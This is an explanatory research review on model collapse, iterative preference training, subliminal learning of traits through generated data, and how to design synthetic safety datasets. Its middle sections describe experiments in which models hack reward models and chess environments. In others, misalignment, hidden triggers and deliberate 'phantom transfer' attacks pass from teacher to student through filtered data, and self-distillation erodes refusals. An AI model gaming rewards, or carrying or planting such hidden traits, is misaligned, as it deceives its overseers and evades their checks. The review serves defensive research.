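Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse, as two small calculations show. In the first, a "model" is just a normal distribution. Each round draws n samples from the current distribution and fits a new one to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

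expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% remains on average (0.99^100), and the corresponding standard deviation is about 61% of the original. If the mean has not moved, the share of cases more than two original standard deviations from it falls from about 4.6% to 0.1%.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero when each round estimates it with the unbiased formula, which divides by n − 1. The expected variance then stays at its original value, but only because a few chains of models have very large variances. For n = 100, the median chain has about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

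The second calculation concerns a category that makes up 1% of cases. The chance that 200 independent samples contain none of it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A generator fitted only to the observed frequencies would then give the category a probability of zero, and further sampling from that generator could not restore it. If each round fits a new generator to 200 samples from the previous one, the overall chance that the category has disappeared is just over half after five rounds and about 70% after ten.

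With 2,000 samples, the chance of losing the category in the first round is about two in a billion. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) find in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. For the normal distribution, the standard deviation approaches zero after roughly n rounds.

A language model does more than copy frequencies. It may still be able to write about a category missing from its latest training data, because it learned about that category in pretraining. The calculation therefore shows how a rare case can be lost, but not how fast a real chatbot would lose it.

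### Replacing data or accumulating them

Both calculations assume that each round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because old text stays on the internet when new text appears. They compared discarding earlier data with accumulating it, so that each model trains on the original data and everything generated since.

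Their mathematical result concerns linear regression. The real data follow y = x · w + noise, where x has d independent, normally distributed components and the noise has variance σ². Each round fits w to the data and uses the fitted value to generate T new labels with fresh noise. The expected test error after n rounds is:

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

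When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, each round replaces the old data with a fully synthetic dataset the same size as the accumulated dataset.

| Rounds | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
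|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 1.64 |

A larger dataset explains part of the benefit, but keeping the old data is what stops the error from growing without limit. The generated labels still raise the error, which can end up 64% higher than if training had stopped after the first round. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that T is at least d + 2, that every round reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of labels, and that nobody filters the labels.

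In the language experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each new model trained on stories written by its predecessor, either alone or together with all the earlier stories. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. A low sampling temperature makes a model choose likely words more often.

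| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

The first row corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 6 to 18 after ten rounds of replacement. A growing, fully synthetic dataset gave a loss of 2.18 in round 4, so the amount of data again explained only part of the difference. The slight improvement with accumulation may come from longer training, because each model made one pass through a larger dataset than the model before it.

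These results are good evidence that keeping old data protects average performance. They are less informative about rare cases, because the model's loss is averaged over very simple stories. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment does not test whether the variety in human writing survives repeated training.

An experiment with images of faces suggests that a model may generate fewer rare details even when data accumulates. The error rose much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, but the model seemed to stop generating features such as glasses. It could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph that contained them, but their scarcity in its generated images would be a problem if those images were used to train the next model.

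Training on accumulated data also takes more compute as the dataset grows. In a test with equal numbers of human and synthetic samples, *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* found no significant difference between mixing in text from earlier generations and using only the latest generation. It notes that earlier work trained on all available data instead of limiting the sample size. For a developer with a fixed budget, the amount of human data that remains may therefore matter more than the number of synthetic generations in the mixture.

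### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that much of the disagreement comes from using the term "model collapse" for different claims. They found eight definitions in the 28 papers they examined. The second column below applies these definitions to the experiments and calculations above.

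| What "collapse" means | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Depends on what counts as catastrophic, which papers often leave undefined |
| Average error rises at all | Yes for OPT-125m and for regression, even when regression data accumulate |
| Average error grows without limit | Yes for regression with replacement, no with accumulation |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Yes for the refitted normal distribution |
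| Additional data bring smaller improvements than before | Not tested |
| Whole groups of real cases vanish or merge | Yes for faces with replacement, which ended as a single type of face |
| Rare cases vanish | Yes for the 1% category, and apparently for glasses |
| Models produce things absent from the real data | Yes for OPT-125m |

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model has collapsed even when they are looking at the same results. In one image experiment with accumulating data, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse because the error had stopped rising.

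A single paper can also mix definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues describe it as the loss of rare cases followed by convergence on a distribution unlike the original. They also prove that, for normal distributions, the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts further away in each round, not because the variance shrinks.

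Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic or unlimited growth in average error unlikely for future large models, because developers pretrain such models with more computation, more and better data, and synthetic text that accumulates alongside real text. They expect rare cases to disappear, but say it is unclear how many or how quickly. Schaeffer and coauthor Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

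They also calculate that, if a model simply copied frequencies, the number of rounds before only one outcome remained would be proportional to the size of the dataset and the variety of the original data. For the public text on the internet, that would take trillions of models. This makes total collapse less of a concern, but a rare category could vanish long before then.

Later papers accept that the definitions differ but do not agree on a replacement. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes that a model collapses if its parameters are almost certain to end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones. It argues that the average error over many training processes is of limited use to a developer who can run only one. The example of a normal distribution refitted with an unbiased variance estimate supports this argument, since the variance averaged over many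 chains never falls even though the typical chain loses most of its variance.

Some of the strongest claims about degradation depend on how it is defined. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), earlier theoretical work showed that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. A model could "collapse" in this sense without getting worse. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions from training on its own output as forgetting, which makes degradation inevitable by definition.

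There is more agreement about loops with no real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still concludes that a fully synthetic loop ends in a single outcome, and that mixed loops are safe only if the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. The claim about mixed loops is harder to reconcile with the results on accumulation. After n rounds, the original data make up 1/n of the training set, so the synthetic share eventually passes any fixed limit below 100%. Yet the error in the regression result stays bounded.

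### What carries over to alignment data

Schaeffer and colleagues limit their forecast to pretraining and acknowledge that other settings may matter. Alignment data differ from scraped web text in ways that can protect rare cases or remove them faster.

Many alignment datasets are used to train models that do not write data for a successor, such as BARRED's small classifiers. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source. The generator's gaps and mistakes would remain, but they would not grow from round to round.

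The training process for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 was closer to a loop, but each round started from a stronger base model, so a topic missing from one round's data could still appear in a later round's.

Developers also choose topics deliberately. If a pipeline requires two examples of a category that makes up 1% of cases in every 200 it generates, the category cannot vanish by chance. But the same problem can occur within a topic. If a developer requests 200 examples about theft and 1% of real cases involve some unusual method, the chance of missing that method is again about 13%. A list of topics also doesn't ensure coverage of a kind of violation that nobody thought to include.

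Filtering can remove rare cases even when samples are unlimited. Suppose a quality filter keeps 90% of common examples but only 45% of a rare kind, perhaps because the rare ones look strange to the model that judges them. If each generator reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, a category that starts at 1% falls to 0.5% after one round and about 0.03% after five. A filter with the opposite bias would make the category more common, so developers need to check what the filter rejects in each category.

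Alignment developers have some advantages in preventing collapse over those who collect text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the main remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows the generator or has labels. A company that generates its own safety data usually meets the first two conditions, but reliable labels for rare cases are harder to get.

### Experiments on preferences and safety

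Preference training can make rare answers rarer in a single round. The usual objective rewards high-scoring answers and penalises departures from the original model with weight β. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r is an answer's score. If 60% of people prefer A, the scores differ by about 0.41. With β at 0.1 and the two answers equally likely before training, the trained model would give B only about 1.7% of the time, although 40% of people prefer it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves this general tendency to over-represent the majority.

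The effect also depends on the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of outputs from 13 models in the open Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. Two versions trained with the same sequence of methods but different data lost different amounts of variety. The study provides direct evidence about alignment training, but it follows models through successive stages of training, not through generations that learn from each other's output.

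Repeated preference training can compound the loss, according to *DIVE* (2025). To counter this, *DIVE* samples more answers to each question and chooses training examples from all previous rounds, which resembles accumulation. *DRIFT* (2025) describes another problem with self-improvement, in which the preferred and rejected answers become so similar that the model learns little from them.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a loop in which a chatbot learns to produce answers that its reward model overrates, and developers then retrain the reward model on new answers from that chatbot. They show that this retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them. They distinguish this from model collapse because the chatbot is exploiting errors in its reward, not just drifting through repeated sampling.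 In small simulations, the problem was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

Their remedy penalises answers according to how training on them would change the reward model. They report that, in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, it produced better-aligned responses than ordinary repeated training. The mathematical explanation assumes that the reward model always has a single best solution, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

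Human selection may not be enough to align models that learn from each other. Earlier work showed that a single model can move towards human preferences if people select the outputs it trains on. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on this work with a simulation of two linked models. When the link was strong, more selection for one model could lower the other's alignment score. The simulation used normal distributions, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens among chatbots.

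The largest measured effect on safety comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They gave a model 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. They gave a copy of the model the same requests, each with a harmless cue such as the word "Excellent". They then trained the model, without the cue, to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities. They repeated this process, using a copy of the updated model at each step.

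The table shows how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, after training on text written with the cue present.

| Model | Before | After repeated training with "Excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% |

The cue "Do not help with my request" did not have this effect, so repetition alone was not responsible. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not have it either, but harmless requests selected for their expected effect did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report scores from the point in training where harmful behaviour scored highest, so the figures show how severe the problem can become rather than what a typical run would produce.

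This experiment shows that repeated training on a model's own safe answers can undo its safety training, but it did not measure whether rare kinds of answer disappeared. It also differs from cases where a generator passes traits to a separate student, because the teacher and student here are versions of the same model.

The claim that safety classifiers would lose rare cases over several generations of retraining remains an extrapolation. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they repeatedly retrained a safety classifier on data from its own training loop and tracked each kind of violation. Average scores could easily hide such a loss. If a classifier stopped recognising a category that makes up 1% of violations, its overall recall would fall by at most one percentage point, and a test with 200 violations would contain only about two examples of the category.

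## Traits that pass from the generating model to its student

Training on a generated dataset can change a student model in ways its developers did not intend, even when the labels are correct and the data is varied. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on data written by another model, the teacher. The student acquired some of the teacher's traits, even though the data was unrelated to them.

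### The owl experiment

In the best-known version, the trait is a preference for owls:

1. The researchers tell a model, in its standing instructions, that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
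5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer through code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

The researchers also fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned. For this teacher, the filter also removed numbers with negative associations, but the students still became misaligned. In another check, shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), so the effect did not depend only on which numbers appeared.

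In a more recent example of a harmful trait, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Owls*) altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at chess by hacking the game environment. They then trained three students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students trained on numbers from an unaltered model or from models with random alterations hacked in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the hacking. However, the three students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

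### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start with the same parameters. For a student that minimises squared error, the argument is:

1. Training on the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point.
2. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about J·Δ. The matrix J records how much the output changes when each parameter changes.
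3. The student is still at the starting point, so J·Δ is also the gap between its output and the teacher's. One training step to reduce that gap moves the student's parameters by η·Jᵀ·J·Δ, where η is the learning rate.
4. The dot product of the student's movement and the teacher's is η·‖J·Δ‖². This cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it.

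If Δ came from one small training step on the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at the trait. This holds whatever the input is about.

In a toy example, the model outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are its parameters, and the student's learning rate is 0.2.

| | a | b | Output on the "numbers" input (2, −1) | Output on the "owl" input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
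| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after owl training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Student after one step on the numbers input | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The student now matches the teacher on the numbers input. It also responds to the owl input a tenth as strongly as the teacher does, though it was never trained on that input. If the numbers input had been (1, −1), the teacher's output on it would have stayed at 0 and the student would have learned nothing.

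The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same parameters and that the student takes a single small training step. Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change. The theorem also sets no minimum on how much of the trait the student acquires. If the two models start from different parameters, the gap between their outputs reflects that difference as well as the trait, so the third step of the argument fails.

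Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps by repeating one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student had the same starting parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

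The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed that way, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small network.

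### Teachers and students from different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues had a similar result with letter counting. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at letter counting, while a control student scored 26.6%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

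More sensitive tests show that a shared start isn't strictly necessary for a trait to pass to the student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences under many settings. They counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. By chance alone, this would rarely happen in more than about 4% of the runs below.

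| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
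| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These results do not contradict the theorem, which gives a condition under which a student will not move away from the teacher but does not rule out transfer under other conditions. Transfer between different models was usually very weak, and weaker still than the medians indicate, because they leave out the runs that failed. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points between two models with different starting parameters and data order. The models were very small, mostly with 160 million parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current chatbots.

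Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in the small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models. Shuffling may therefore remove much more of the signal in some models than in others.

### The effect of data and training method

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, published in May 2026, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the teacher's influence from that of the data. They made teachers by fine-tuning aligned models on harmful responses to one kind of request, such as medical advice. Students started from the same aligned models and learned in one of three ways:

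- **Ordinary fine-tuning** used the teacher's written responses.
- **Off-policy distillation** used the same responses, but trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- **On-policy distillation** had the student write the responses. The teacher only supplied the probability of each token that the student had written.

The training prompts were harmless. Two of the methods used the teacher's responses to the broad prompts, after a model had removed any responses that seemed misaligned. The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave coherent but misaligned answers in later tests. The original model did so 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

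| Training method | Trained on broad everyday prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% (28.0% in a second table) |

The everyday prompts covered 29 subjects, including health and sport, and the tests asked for advice and criticism on medicine and sport. The everyday prompts are therefore a fairly weak test of transfer through unrelated data. Mathematics is a stricter test, and misalignment still rose to several times the original rate. It rose less than with everyday prompts, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples. When the students learned the teacher's probabilities on the benchmark's own solutions, rather than on solutions the teacher had written, the misalignment rate was 21.8%. The teacher had written none of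 that text, so inspecting it could not have revealed the problem.

In another test, Askin and colleagues swapped the responses of two teachers based on Qwen3-14B, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. Students of the medical-tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on that teacher's own responses, and 51.7% when trained on the sports-summary teacher's. For students of the sports-summary teacher, the figures were 16.4% on its own responses and 12.8% on the other teacher's. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data affect how much of it the student picks up.

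Misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. A teacher that gave bad medical advice had more effect on its student's advice about finance than on the student's summaries of medical texts. The same was true of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained directly on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave more widely. In experiments with an artificial language, misalignment also spread further on tasks the model had learned well.

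Work by Dubiński and colleagues also suggests that access to the teacher's probabilities makes transfer easier. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, along with its probabilities, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. Without the probabilities, a student needed 4.5 million sequences and reached 17.0% at best.

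### Fragile in some settings

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additions. The size of these additions depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but to only 10.3% at rank 512. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The title's claim is too strong, though, because Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026) with a different kind of teacher.

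The result also depended on the student's standing instructions. It was 50.4% when the student was tested with the same instructions as in training, and 12.9% with no instructions.

Some traits also transfer better than others. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed direction to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Across 16 animals, a preference passed to students more strongly if adding its direction to the original model produced that preference. None of the four preferences that failed this test transferred. This explanation fits simple preferences well but may not cover everything. In the letter-counting experiment, the best single direction gave 48.8% accuracy, while the best student reached 59.8%.

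### Countermeasures

Filtering by content has done poorly at preventing this transfer. Gisler and colleagues told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser. When the sentences criticised dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect was weaker for most other animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant. Askin and colleagues filtered out misaligned responses during on-policy distillation. The filter rejected 15–20% of the student's responses but did not reduce the final rate of misalignment.

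Using a generator from a different model family is probably the best simple precaution, because traits usually transfer weakly between different models. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate attack that worked across model families and survived paraphrasing by another model. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, paraphrasing had removed the signal in earlier work on number sequences, so its effectiveness seems to depend on the data. A paraphraser that shares the student's base model could also pass on its own traits.

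Changes to the student's training have had mixed results. Liminal training penalises the student for departing from its original predictions early on, then gradually relaxes the penalty. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method substantially reduced the transfer of animal preferences and preserved much of the intended learning. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, however, it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because the student kept acquiring the trait as the penalty faded. Removing the harmful component of each update worked much better there, but it requires labelled examples of the trait and so cannot protect against a trait that nobody suspects.

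*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for finding and blocking hidden traits without harming performance on the intended task. It was tested on animal preferences in one Qwen model, so it is not yet known whether it would catch traits such as selective dishonesty. Developers can also retrain an affected student with an aligned teacher. Askin and colleagues found that this returned misalignment to near its original rate, but developers must already know that something is wrong and have a teacher they can trust.

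### Provenance and tests of the student

Since a filter may miss such a trait, developers need to record where each generated example came from. A useful record would include the generator's base model, fine-tuning and standing instructions, and any model that later rewrote or scored the example. Developers can then test the generator itself for unwanted traits.

Testing the generator may not predict what a student will learn. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to have a preference using documents that expressed it. The teachers were about as biased whether the preference appeared at the start or the end of the documents, but those trained with it at the start passed on much less of it. Developers therefore need to test the student too, ideally against a control student trained on an unaltered generator's answers to the same prompts.

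These tests should use the instructions and kinds of prompt that the student will receive in deployment. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, a test without the training instructions would have missed most of the preference for wolves. Similarly, a test without female names would have found nothing wrong with the students that answered in French.

### Untested in safety classifiers and weak-to-strong training

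There appears to be no published test of subliminal learning in safety classifiers trained on generated data, or in students trained on a weak supervisor's labels. The closest studies concern models that judge responses instead of writing them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge told to love an animal chooses between number sequences written by a neutral student, which then trains on those choices. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge's scores alone, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

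The risk probably varies among the cases in earlier sections. OpenAI's weak supervisors and strong students were of different sizes, so they could not have started with the same parameters. BARRED also used different models for writing the data and for classifying. But NVIDIA used chatbots built on early versions of Nemotron-4 to write data for later versions of the same model, which is closer to the conditions in which traits pass most easily.

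A direct test on a safety classifier would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a generator to be lenient about one kind of violation, have it write and label examples of other kinds only, and train a classifier on them. If the classifier missed more violations of the first kind than a control did, the leniency would have passed through correctly labelled data about other violations. Researchers could run the test with a classifier built on the generator's own base model, then with one from another model family, to see how much protection a change of generator provides.

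## Setting the parameters of a generated dataset within a budget

A developer who generates a dataset has to decide what goes into it and how to split the budget among generation, checking and human work. The table lists seven settings and a way to measure each.

| Setting | What it changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic coverage | Which kinds of case the trained model can handle | Examples per topic, and accuracy on real cases of each topic |
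| Class balance | How readily a classifier flags content | Share of violations in the dataset and in real traffic |
| Closeness to the policy boundary | How well a classifier separates similar cases, and how many labels are wrong | Share of examples on which independent labellers disagree |
| Language | Performance for users who don't write in English | Detection and false-positive rates in each language, on text by native speakers |
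| Choice of generator | The style, variety, errors and price of the examples | Scores of small students trained on samples of equal cost |
| Filtering threshold | The accuracy of accepted examples, and which unusual ones the filter removes | Acceptance rate, and human checks of accepted and rejected examples |
| Share of human data | How closely the dataset follows real cases and human judgement | Performance on real cases as the share changes |

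The settings affect each other. For instance, examples close to the policy boundary are harder to label, so a developer who wants more of them will usually have to reject more drafts or pay for more human checks.

### Coverage and boundary cases in two datasets

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts documents into 51 security subcategories. GPT-4 wrote 33,100 examples covering all of them, then more for subcategories that still had too few. Together, these two batches made up 50.7% of the final training set of 78,358 examples, and examples designed to be difficult made up another 7.8%.

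GPT-4 initially wrote 6,400 of the difficult examples. The paper calls all of them hard negatives, but only 2,500 were safe documents that looked dangerous, which is the usual meaning of the term. Another 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked safe, and 900 were boundary cases such as partly redacted files. A classifier needs the first kind to reduce false alarms and the second to reduce missed violations.

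*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose developers, like Anthropic, generated its data from a written constitution. Of the 1,259,451 records, 35.0% are harmful, 17.2% are ordinary harmless requests, and 47.9% are harmless requests close to the boundary of a particular rule, which serve to prevent false alarms.

A dataset that covers every topic can still contain unrealistic examples. A developer could measure realism with a discriminator, which Lakara and colleagues used to improve their generator's prompt. If the discriminator can pick out the generated example in a pair only about half the time, it can't tell generated text from real text. A developer can also keep only the generated examples that are most similar to real data, an approach that *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes as a key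 idea in this area. But this filter may discard examples of a new kind of violation because they resemble nothing in the real sample.

### Correcting for class balance

Generated datasets contain far more violations than real traffic does. This helps a classifier learn, but it makes the classifier's performance on a similar test misleading. The share of flags that are correct, or precision, depends on the prevalence of violations:

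precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the prevalence, d is the share of violations the classifier detects, and f is the false-positive rate. The table uses d = 95% and f = 0.1%.

| Prevalence | Violations caught per million items | False alarms per million items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

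At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the classifier is the same in every row. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.01%. Confirming this takes a lot of real text. If the classifier flagged none of 30,000 permitted items, a developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.01%.

The classifier's scores need correcting too. If it trained on equal numbers of violations and permitted examples, its probabilities apply to a world in which half of all content breaks the policy. The correction multiplies the odds:

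real odds = training odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

π_t is the share of violations in the training set. With π_t at 50% and π at 1 in 10,000, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999. A score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, then corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. A score has to exceed 0.9999 before a violation is more likely than not.

This correction assumes that the scores are well calibrated and that real and generated data differ only in their proportion of violations. If generated violations are also more obvious than real ones, the correction will give the wrong answer. Setting the threshold on real traffic, as Anthropic did, is safer but requires enough traffic to measure very low rates.

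Developers can also weight the two classes differently during training, as *StepGuard* (2026) does for a classifier that checks an AI agent's individual steps. With weights based on class counts, ratios of 25:75 and 75:25 gave scores within two points of each other. On 100 human-labelled records of agents at work, a further balancing method raised accuracy from 68% to 76% on safe records and from 82% to 88% on unsafe ones. The classifier still wrongly flagged 24% of safe records, though half of those contained failed attacks, so they were probably harder to classify than records of ordinary use.

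### A weak generator and a strong one at equal cost

Developers often generate data with the strongest model they can afford. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested whether the same money would be better spent on more examples from a weaker model. Their reasoning starts from the cost of generation. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, so for solutions of similar length:

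samples from weak model = (P_strong / P_weak) × samples from strong model

Bansal and colleagues used Google's Gemma2-9B as the weak generator and Gemma2-27B as the strong one, so the weak model could write three solutions with the compute the strong model needed for one. The low budget allowed three solutions per problem from the weak model or one from the strong model, and the high budget allowed 30 or 10. The problems came from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and MATH, which is harder. The researchers kept only solutions whose final answer matched the known one.

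A weak model can make up for its lower ability with more attempts. Suppose the strong model has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt and the weak model has a 10% chance. In three attempts, the weak model has a 27% chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9³).

The table shows the advantage of the weak model's data over the strong model's at equal compute. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The gains in student accuracy are relative, so a gain of 6% would raise a score of 40% to 42.4%.

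| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM-8K, low budget | GSM-8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B, a separate student | +6.0% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-9B, trained on its own data or the strong model's | +3.8% | +2.0% | +1.5% | No difference |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-27B, trained on the weak model's data or its own | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

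The last row is the weak-to-strong case. The larger model learned more from a smaller model's solutions than from its own, because the same budget produced more of them. When Bansal and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, the smaller model's data were worse. They suspect this result is why earlier work favoured strong generators.

The weak model's data also contained more errors. Faulty reasoning that still reached the right answer was 7% more common in its accepted solutions on MATH and 2% more common on GSM-8K. These figures come from a human check of only 50 solutions per model, but an automatic check of 500 showed a similar pattern. Students trained on the weak model's data did not reason badly more often than other students.

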